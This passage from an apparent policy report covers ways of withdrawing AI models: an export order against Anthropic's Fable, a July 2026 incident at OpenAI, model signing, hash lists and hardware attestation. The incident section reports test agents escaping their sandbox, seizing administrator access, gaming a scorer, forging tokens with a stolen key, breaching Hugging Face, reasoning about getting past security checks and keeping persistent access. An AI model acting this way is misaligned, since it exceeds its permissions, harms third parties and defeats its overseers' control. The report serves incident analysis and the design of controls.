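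The government has a better case about Anthropic's response. Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company might therefore have been able to offer a fix sooner, although the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards are a weaker justification for an emergency order.

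### A power made for exports

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It can send them quickly because it doesn't need to issue a public rule. Kessler testified that the letters also don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The public couldn't read this letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

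*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers goods or technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This second ground had never been used to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

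Using a hosted model may not even count as an export. A customer in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that at least some members thought it lacked that power.

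Commerce could answer that access leaks the technology gradually. With enough questions and answers, a rival can train its own model to imitate the original, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese developers doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

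Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the directive. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate voluntarily. The case also comes up in the debate over the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill covered below.

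Anthropic wrote that government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

### The return, and what customers lost

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. According to 9to5Mac, his letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

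Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. It had been unavailable for about 18 days, roughly five times as long as it had been on sale before the shutdown. Customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised to restore it there "as quickly as possible".

Nobody seems to have published a count of interrupted jobs or an estimate of the cost. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure includes everyone who could use it, whether or not they relied on it after three days. Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8, and those that had barely begun to use Fable may have lost little more than the time spent setting it up. Security teams with access to Mythos probably found it harder to replace. Axios reported that its removal had weakened US allies' cyber capabilities. The letter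 of June 26 didn't help security teams abroad, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working to restore access for its international partners.

European politicians who had no part in the dispute also reacted sharply. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable when Anthropic switched it off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that those who control such infrastructure can unplug it. According to Nolan, the shutdown strengthened calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under a country's own control.

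Andrew Bloster of Black Duck, a software security company, said in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that security leaders were now wary of depending on hosted models that can vanish from the global market. A company that switches to an open-weight model on its own machines avoids that risk, but the model's developer can't shut it off in the same way.

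## July 2026: OpenAI's agents regain access after their credentials are revoked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests were internal, and OpenAI had left out the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work so that it could measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research.

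Anthropic withdrew Fable within a few hours, and the model did not resist. OpenAI shut down the last known copy in the research model's family on July 29, which was 32 days after its first security alert about the agents.

### The shared service

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. To let agents install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

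In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to training runs in May, when agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory. By May 26, some had also used it to contact websites. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed an agent doing both. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in Artifactory to give the shared credential administrator privileges. They then created their own administrator accounts, so revoking the shared credential alone would no longer have locked them out.

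### June 27 to July 8: the first alert and the first revocation

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI has not published their reasons. Two days later the agents could run their own commands on Artifactory.

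The agents' traffic crashed the service late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and other signs that someone had taken over as administrator. They took Artifactory offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on July 6 they brought a fresh copy online without the old message board. They also removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the route that had led to administrator access.

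Tests resumed on July 7, and the earliest run METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC. By 00:06 on July 8, agents had reached a public website. That afternoon they had a new message board, made of folder names, which they could write to without logging in.

The revocation seems to have worked. OpenAI's chronology records no later use of the cancelled credentials, and when agents tried to become administrators again on July 9, they failed. But they no longer needed the old credentials, because they had found other flaws in Artifactory and functions that anyone on the network could use. Cancelling credentials could not fix these weaknesses in the service that enforced access. On July 9 the service also issued agents new anonymous tokens valid for a year.

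### The exposed Hugging Face credentials

On July 10 an agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the platform and posted them to the message board. The credentials still worked despite being public, like many of the leaked keys that GitGuardian tracks.

Agents combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, one of the company's servers returned secret configuration data to an agent, and 26 minutes later working production credentials were on the message board. Over the weekend, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 12 they forged a token with signing material taken from the company and used the token to download a 731 MB private file.

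The message board made each stolen credential much harder to contain, because stopping the agent that found it would have done little good once hundreds of others could read it. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an unidentified outside process probably killed them. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The stoppage may have slowed the attack more than any deliberate measure up to that point, but enough agents survived to steal a signing key the next day.

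### What Hugging Face could revoke

Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them removed from a customer's sandbox they were using as a base. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, Hugging Face said it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials, begun replacing others as a precaution, and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also closed the flaws the agents had first used to get in and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

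These measures protected Hugging Face but could not stop the agents, which were running on somebody else's computers. Hugging Face did not know whose computers they were or which model was behind the agents. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know that they were the intruders. On July 17, it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

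OpenAI's responders discovered the link to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. For a week, Hugging Face had known about the break-in but had no way to switch off the agents, while OpenAI, which could have done so, did not know it needed to. The agents had also used accounts on other services. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* puts the total at four accounts on four services, two of them with read-only access.

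### Why a lost signing key defeats revocation

At 08:46 UTC on July 13, agents obtained the key Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. They used it to forge an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Half an hour later, they were using the token to list the service's users, groups and permissions.

A thief can use the stolen key to forge self-contained tokens that pass a server's check just as genuine ones do, and can choose their permissions and expiry times. Revoking a token means adding it to a list of refused tokens, which requires knowing that it exists. The issuer has no record of forged tokens because it didn't issue them.

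Revoking forged tokens one at a time would barely interrupt the thief's access, even if the security team worked quickly. Suppose the team needs ten minutes to find and revoke each forged token, and the thief needs one second to make the next. The thief then has access for 600 of every 601 seconds. The server could refuse tokens that the issuer never created if it looked up every token in the issuer's records, but developers use self-contained tokens largely to avoid that lookup.

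The remedy is to replace the signing key and make every server refuse tokens signed with the old one. This blocks far more than revoking a single token would, because it invalidates all of them at once, genuine as well as forged. Every person and program that relied on a genuine token then has to sign in again.

Replacing the key is also not enough if the thief has already acted as an administrator. An administrator can create ordinary accounts that don't depend on the forged token, copy other secrets or change the software, and the altered software might leak the new key. The operator therefore has to use clean copies to rebuild the systems that trusted the old key, and replace any other secrets the thief could have read.

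On July 19, in a separate test run, agents based on a different internal model from the same family as OpenAI's upcoming Astra searched a part of Artifactory that needed no login. They found signing-key material that the earlier agents had left there, along with code for forging tokens. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft of July 13, so the stolen key still worked six days later. Ending the earlier runs would not have prevented this, because the key was in storage where any later agent could find it.

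This time the agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. They gained administrator control over a cluster of research machines and read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Replacing the Artifactory key would still leave hundreds of other secrets exposed. OpenAI began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It also cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment, so the old signing key presumably no longer gave access to anything there.

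### July 19 to 29: the final shutdown

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. It concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory, and OpenAI did not yet link it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets and created another administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

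| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and blocked new ExploitGym runs |
| July 23 | By this date, staff had reported all workloads on the family of research models shut down and the weights locked |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference (running the model) on the main research model, and on models derived from it |
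| July 29 | Shut down one more checkpoint from the same family |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. The one shut down on July 29 had little traffic, which is probably why the earlier search missed it. OpenAI also says it stopped all work on the main model on July 25, two days after the whole model family had supposedly been shut down. The July 23 report may have covered only some kinds of work, or it may have been wrong.

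Removing the accounts and repositories took hours, but finding the copies of the models took ten days. Developers save many checkpoints of each model, and researchers may copy them for experiments or build other models from them. A useful inventory would list where each copy is stored, which machines have loaded it, who can restart it and which later models came from it, since those models may have picked up the behaviour that prompted the shutdown.

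OpenAI had nearly ideal conditions, since it was searching its own research systems for models it had never released. A developer whose models also run on several cloud services would have more places to search and need other companies' help. OpenAI has since moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and begun to change their encryption keys. It told METR that even its researchers could no longer use the main model.

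### Which failures mattered most

Late detection probably did the most damage. The agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert of July 19. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after improving its monitors on the same kind of behaviour, so it may be optimistic. Still, the agents often wrote openly that they were attacking a third party with leaked credentials, so their reasoning contained plenty of evidence for a monitor to detect.

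Better software would have solved only part of the problem. One team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the board was. They treated the incident only as a break-in to be fixed, but it was also a sign of how these models behaved when they got stuck.

OpenAI could have stopped the run on June 27 but decided not to. The alert had worked, the responders had found the right source, and OpenAI controlled the machines. Stopping the run would probably have ended the agents' administrator access eight days sooner. It is much less certain that this would have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI might well have fixed the known flaw and restarted the tests, as it did in July.

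The July 7 restart looks like the more damaging mistake. Responders had already seen agents take over a shared service, yet OpenAI put the agents back on the same kind of test with access to a rebuilt version of that service. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but it had much less reason to think that agents that had found one unknown flaw would not find another.

Forged credentials mattered less for the break-in at Hugging Face than for the access agents gained afterward. The agents had already been inside Hugging Face's systems for two days when they stole OpenAI's signing key. They did get a large private file with a token they forged using Hugging Face's own material. The stolen key mainly let a separate run become administrator on July 19 without repeating the original theft.

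The incomplete model inventory slowed the shutdown, but OpenAI has reported no harm from the checkpoint it found last. Missing the leftover signing key was worse. A list of what the agents had taken and where they had put it would have been at least as useful as the model inventory, but OpenAI could hardly have started one before it noticed the theft.

### The 30-minute rule

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the 30-minute pause rule described earlier. The rule applies to the monitoring system's highest-priority alerts, which signal a likely violation of a critical security boundary and go to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a run can continue after such an alert only if staff clear the alert within 30 minutes.

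If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on July 19, and staff had received the page at once, they would have had to pause the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. On July 11, however, credentials from Hugging Face's server appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after the server's first leak. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to send an alert after its monitoring detects a problem, so the whole process could take an hour. That would be much faster than eleven days, but fast agents could still steal and share a credential before anyone paused them.

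Control Room, the stop system described earlier, needs at most 35 seconds once someone has decided to intervene, so most of the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond, and on tools to halt every test of a certain type or every test that uses a certain kind of agent. It is also setting clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

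Automatic shutdown would remove the hesitation of June 27, but false alarms would be more disruptive because nobody would check them first. Monitoring also adds computing overhead, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the models it watches. The company has at least shown that it will accept substantial delays after an incident. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

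OpenAI has since extended some automatic stopping to its customers' agents. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem. Coverage depends on which interface a customer's program uses and how it preserves the conversation. Because the review runs alongside the agent's work, a harmful action may be complete before the system stops the conversation. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep requiring human approval for important actions.

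### Were the agents trying to avoid shutdown?

The published evidence suggests that the agents were mostly trying to pass their test. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already worked out the secret string by other means, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found it as well. METR found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour were interested in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it.

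The agents' reactions to losing access also fit this explanation. When Hugging Face revoked the credentials, one agent considered making a new token but decided to wait. Another assumed that the service was overloaded, and a third posted on the message board that the token no longer worked. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

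Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. This suggests that their own survival was not their main concern. Their willingness to help each other also made the group harder to stop, because agents left files and notes for those that came after them. The agent that started the main board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of other agents.

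More worryingly, agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and they created accounts and tokens that would last well beyond a single task. METR found few signs that the agents were trying to hide from people, but none of those it studied tried to warn a human.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that it might not have noticed if the model had misled it. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR says that any removal important to its conclusions was explained. The investigation ended with the events of July 13, so it did not cover the agents that reused the signing key or how any agents behaved while OpenAI was shutting them down. Neither company describes telling the agents to stop and watching whether they obeyed, as researchers do in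 the shutdown-resistance experiments covered below.

An agent's motive may make little difference at first to someone trying to cut it off. An agent that only wants to finish its task still has a reason to replace a revoked credential that the task requires. The motive matters more for prevention, because an agent willing to give up on an impossible task has less reason to look for a way around the block. OpenAI says it is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop safely.

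## Signed weights and hashes: refusing to run an unapproved model

A model can't run until a server loads its weights, so a check at loading could stop a withdrawn model even on machines that nobody thought to search. Developers can already sign a model's files, and a server can verify the signature before loading them. But a signature can stop a model only if the loader, the program that reads the weights into memory, refuses files that fail the check. In 2026 developers still leave most of the checking to whoever runs the model.

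### How signing and checking work

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A large model may consist of dozens of weight files, plus a settings file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The signing program computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the signature in a small separate file, leaving the weights unchanged. Because the signature covers the whole list, swapping in one file from another version makes the check fail.

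A server can then check the model in four steps:

1. It checks the signature on the manifest with the signer's public key.
2. It checks that the signer is one its owner has chosen to trust.
3. It hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest.
4. It loads the model only if everything matches.

Checking who made the signature matters because anyone can make a valid signature with their own key. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check that a specific IBM account made the signature.

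Many developers use Sigstore, a set of open-source signing services, to avoid having to guard a signing key for years. As Sigstore's *Security model* explains, the software creates a key pair that exists only in memory. A service called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the developer's existing account, for instance with Google or GitHub. The developer signs while the certificate is valid, and a public log called Rekor stores the signature and the certificate. The log entry proves that the developer signed before the certificate expired, so the signature can still be verified long afterward.

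Hashing a large model needn't delay loading. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed it on 140 GB of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing them in a separate pass afterwards increased the total time from 37 minutes to 57.

### Who signs and who checks

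NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA also uses the OpenSSF format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that agents use. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF format, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting the format.

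There seems to be no recent count of how many open-weight models are signed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Those signatures covered changes to a repository, not a finished set of weights, and the count predates the OpenSSF format.

Signature checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares checksums (short values computed from each file), which catches damaged downloads, but checking the signature is a separate task for the customer. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run a command to check them. These steps verify the fresh download, not the copy that a running server has already loaded.

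Some automatic enforcement exists for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage programs across large groups of servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that keeps a program from starting if its model fails verification. Sigstore describes the add-on as alpha, an early test version. A program that lacks a certain label when Kubernetes creates it starts unchecked. As of July 2026, Kliukovkin still described enforcement as manual at the point where servers download their models.

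OpenSSF wants model hubs to sign each model at upload, verify the signature automatically and display the result. This would spare users some work, but a "signed" badge on a web page doesn't stop a server from loading a model without one.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The signer may not be the developer. In NVIDIA's instructions, which use Meta's Llama 3.1 as their example, the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta trained them.

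A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. A developer can sign a dangerous model, perhaps without knowing it is dangerous. The signature would also pass if someone had interfered with the training before the developer signed. Differences in hardware and software change the numbers that training produces, so, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, no independent party can recompute a model and detect tampering from a hash that doesn't match.

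A signature also doesn't show that anyone still has permission to run the model. The June order against Fable 5 didn't alter the model's files, so any signature on them would still have passed the day after the shutdown. Kliukovkin describes a related weakness, in which someone who controls the storage supplies an older version of a model, which passes because the developer signed it. A stricter check would also compare the model's name and version with the ones the operator expects.

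A signature is even less useful to customers of a hosted model, who see only its answers. Sharif notes in an Internet draft on attesting AI models that Sigstore covers stored model files but not the model's output. Customers therefore can't use the signature to tell which model produced an answer.

### A loader that refuses

Kliukovkin has proposed a stricter loader for KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. The component that downloads the weights would check them before passing them to the model server. It could compare their hash with the expected hash in the deployment's settings, verify a signature, or do both. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July.

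In "enforce" mode, the server doesn't start if the check fails, the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. Failing closed is necessary because someone who can alter the stored weights can usually delete the signature beside them. It also lets that person keep new servers from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the right trade-off. A "warn" mode, meant for companies still moving to signed models, reports the problem but starts the server anyway. Kliukovkin warns against treating it as a security control.

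An operator could use such a loader as a kill mechanism by removing the model's hash from the settings or no longer trusting its signature. Copies already running would keep answering requests, because the check happens only once, at the start. Even a restart might not trigger the check, since Kubernetes can restart the main program without repeating the steps that came before it.

The operator would therefore have to shut down the running copies as well. Large services use software that starts new copies automatically when traffic rises, and a loader that refuses the model prevents that software, or an engineer who missed the announcement, from starting it again.

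### Forbidden hashes and permitted hashes

A loader can either block models on a forbidden list or run only models on a permitted list. A forbidden list is less disruptive because it doesn't affect people who run other models. But it blocks only exact copies, since any edit to a model changes its hash.

Ordinary use produces many inexact copies of a model. People who run models on their own machines mostly use quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory and are often made by someone other than the developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines files in GGUF, a common format for such versions. One publisher offered 23 quantized versions of a single small Qwen model. A forbidden list would need a separate entry for each, and more for every other publisher's versions.

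Even the same quantization process doesn't always produce the same file. Liu and Tsai quantized one set of weights on two kinds of processor with the software's default settings, and the resulting files differed in three of the four formats they tried because the processors rounded numbers slightly differently. This had almost no effect on quality in the format they tested, where two versions that differed in this way scored within 0.06% of each other on a standard measure of text prediction. But such versions have different hashes, so a hash list treats them as unrelated files.

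A permitted list handles unknown copies much better than a forbidden list. A forbidden list would have caught the last checkpoint that OpenAI shut down in July only if someone had known about it and added its hash. With a permitted list, no server could have loaded that checkpoint unless someone had approved it, whether or not it appeared in the inventory.

The drawback is that somebody has to approve every legitimate version, including quantized ones, and it is hard to base that approval on evidence. In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None of the 198 with suitable files recorded enough about how the file was made for an outsider to rebuild it exactly from that record. Whoever quantizes a model can sign the resulting file, but the signature proves only who made it, not that it is a faithful copy of the developer's model.

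The gap looks fixable. After supplying two details missing from the model's description, Liu and Tsai could rebuild seven of eight files from four of those repositories bit for bit on a standard PC processor. They also tried to distinguish tampering from harmless rounding differences with a statistical test. The test detected widespread random changes above a certain size but missed a small targeted one, so they recommend exact rebuilding. A company that controls its own servers can more simply quantize the model itself and allow only that version to run.

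Anyone who can edit either list can change which models run on the servers that follow it. They can block a legitimate model by adding it to a forbidden list or deleting it from a permitted one, and they can let a dangerous model run by adding it to a permitted list. A permitted list is the more tempting target for sabotage because blanking or damaging it stops every model at once.

Both also depend on a loader that the operator can't replace. This is realistic within a company, where administrators can keep other staff from changing the loader. It is much less realistic for an open-weight model on someone else's computer, where the owner chooses the software. Some proposals address this by having the chip report what it loads, as the section on hardware attestation explains.

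### What certificate revocation on the web suggests

Websites have used signed permissions with expiry dates for decades. A certificate authority signs a certificate that ties a site's name to its public key, and the visitor's browser checks it. If a thief copies the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but this only helps if the revocation reaches the browser.

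A browser could check whether a certificate had been revoked by asking the authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Browsers generally loaded the site anyway if no answer came, because refusing would have made sites unreachable whenever the authority's service had a fault. Because the check failed open, it could fail just when an attacker was interfering with the connection. McPherrin (2026), writing for the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation "an unreliable system" that leaves many users exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days.

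Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since each query told the authority which site someone at a particular IP address was visiting. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Google's certificate authority postponed the end of its own OCSP support to May 1, 2026, because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025).

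Certificate authorities are also shortening lifetimes, so that less depends on revocation. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* and its related notices give this timetable:

| Date | Certificate lifetime |
|---|---|
| Since 2015 | 90 days by default |
| January 2026 | 160 hours, for those who choose it |
| May 13, 2026 | 45 days, for early adopters |
| 2027 | 64 days by default |
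| By February 2028 | 45 days at most |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days at most for the whole industry |

With a 160-hour certificate, a stolen key is useful for less than a week even if every revocation check fails. A 90-day certificate makes that period 13.5 times as long.

A model signature made with Sigstore remains valid after its certificate expires, because the certificate only has to be valid when the developer signs. A website's certificate, by contrast, must be valid when someone visits the site. To make a model's approval expire, a developer would have to issue a separate permission to run it, perhaps for a week at a time, and loaders would have to demand a current one. Loaders would also have to check again when the permission expired, or a server that never restarted could run the model indefinitely.

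Status checks are in some ways easier for models than for websites. A company that starts 10,000 model servers a day would need only 10,000 checks a day, a tiny fraction of what Let's Encrypt handled. Failing closed would also do less harm, because a fault in the status service would block new copies without stopping running ones. The privacy problem would be smaller, but whoever answered the queries would still learn which models a company runs and when it starts them.

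The more serious difference is that a browser checks a certificate to protect its own user, while a loader that refuses a withdrawn model may be acting against the wishes of the person who runs it. Web revocation worked poorly even though users had good reason to want the checks to work, so a scheme that relies on a reluctant operator's software will probably do worse.

### The signing key and the mathematics behind it

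The publisher of a model normally holds its signing key. NVIDIA keeps the private key for its catalogue and publishes a certificate that anyone can use to check signatures. Someone who stole such a key could sign any model, and loaders that trust the key would accept it. In a similar attack in July, agents used OpenAI's signing key to forge administrator tokens.

The remedy for a stolen signing key is again to replace it and make every loader reject the old one. The publisher also has to re-sign every model still in use, which is quick because only the manifests need new signatures. Updating every loader takes longer, and a loader that drops the old key before the new signatures arrive will refuse legitimate models. A public log should help, because its entries can show which signatures were made before the theft.

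Losing a key is less dangerous, but it stops the publisher from signing new versions. Existing signatures still pass, and if loaders accept a withdrawal only when that key has signed it, the publisher can't withdraw old versions either.

Google (2025) recommends Sigstore partly because the average developer doesn't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. Sigstore leaves no lasting key to steal, but an intruder who takes over a developer's account might be able to sign in the developer's name. So could someone who compromised the company that runs the accounts, or Fulcio, the service that issues Sigstore's certificates. According to Sigstore, a fraudulent certificate is useless unless it appears in a public log, where others can spot it, but misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services may go undetected if no outsider watches the logs. Until someone notices the fraud, loaders could accept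 the signature.

All of these schemes also assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, so the public can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any method developers use to sign models. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use, but it too declined to name them, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

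Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and to finish critical systems first.

If a method used to sign models ever failed, publishers would have to sign their manifests again with a sound one. Every loader would also have to stop accepting the old method, because a forger could otherwise keep using it.

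## Hardware attestation: trusting a chip's report of what it runs

A loader that refuses withdrawn models is useful only if the machine's owner can't replace it. Attestation lets an outsider check whether the owner has done so. The chip signs a report of the software it has started, and the model's developer withholds the key that decrypts the weights unless the report is satisfactory. In principle, this lets the developer shut down the model on other people's machines. But in October 2025 researchers forged such reports with equipment costing under $1,000, and the manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to withstand that kind of attack.

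### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Attestation is part of confidential computing. Normally, a server's administrators can read everything in its memory, including the weights of any model it runs. Confidential computing encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine (a computer created in software on the server) and keeps the server's administrators out of it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older system, SGX, protects single programs. Nvidia offers a confidential computing mode for its GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations.

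A report comes about in four steps:

1. The manufacturer places a different secret in each chip and issues a certificate for a key that belongs to that chip.
2. When a protected machine starts, the chip measures the software, which means that it computes hashes of what it loads.
3. The chip signs the measurements, together with details such as its firmware version, using a key that derives from the secret.
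4. A remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.

The remote party usually supplies a random number for the chip to include in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for strengthening these reports, calls whoever checks them the verifier and whoever acts on the result the relying party, though one company can be both.

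A server with Nvidia GPUs needs two reports, one for the processor and one for the GPU. In the arrangement Intel's documentation describes, an Intel service checks the processor, while an Nvidia service compares the GPU's measurements with reference values. The GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *C8s* (2026) notes that the GPU has to be paired with a processor that supports confidential computing, so a weakness in the processor can undermine the GPU's protection too.

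An attestation report describes the software at launch, so it won't show whether an intruder took over the program later. It identifies the model only if the measured software checks the weights, for example against a signed manifest. It doesn't give the machine's location, a gap that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out in Nvidia's system. The relying party must also trust the manufacturer on many points. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult for researchers to inspect.

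### Withholding the key to the weights

To use attestation as a kill mechanism, the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The encrypted file can then go anywhere. When a customer's machine starts, it sends the server a report. The server checks that the report shows an approved loader on a genuine chip and that the customer still has permission to run the model. If both checks pass, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected machine can read, and the loader decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

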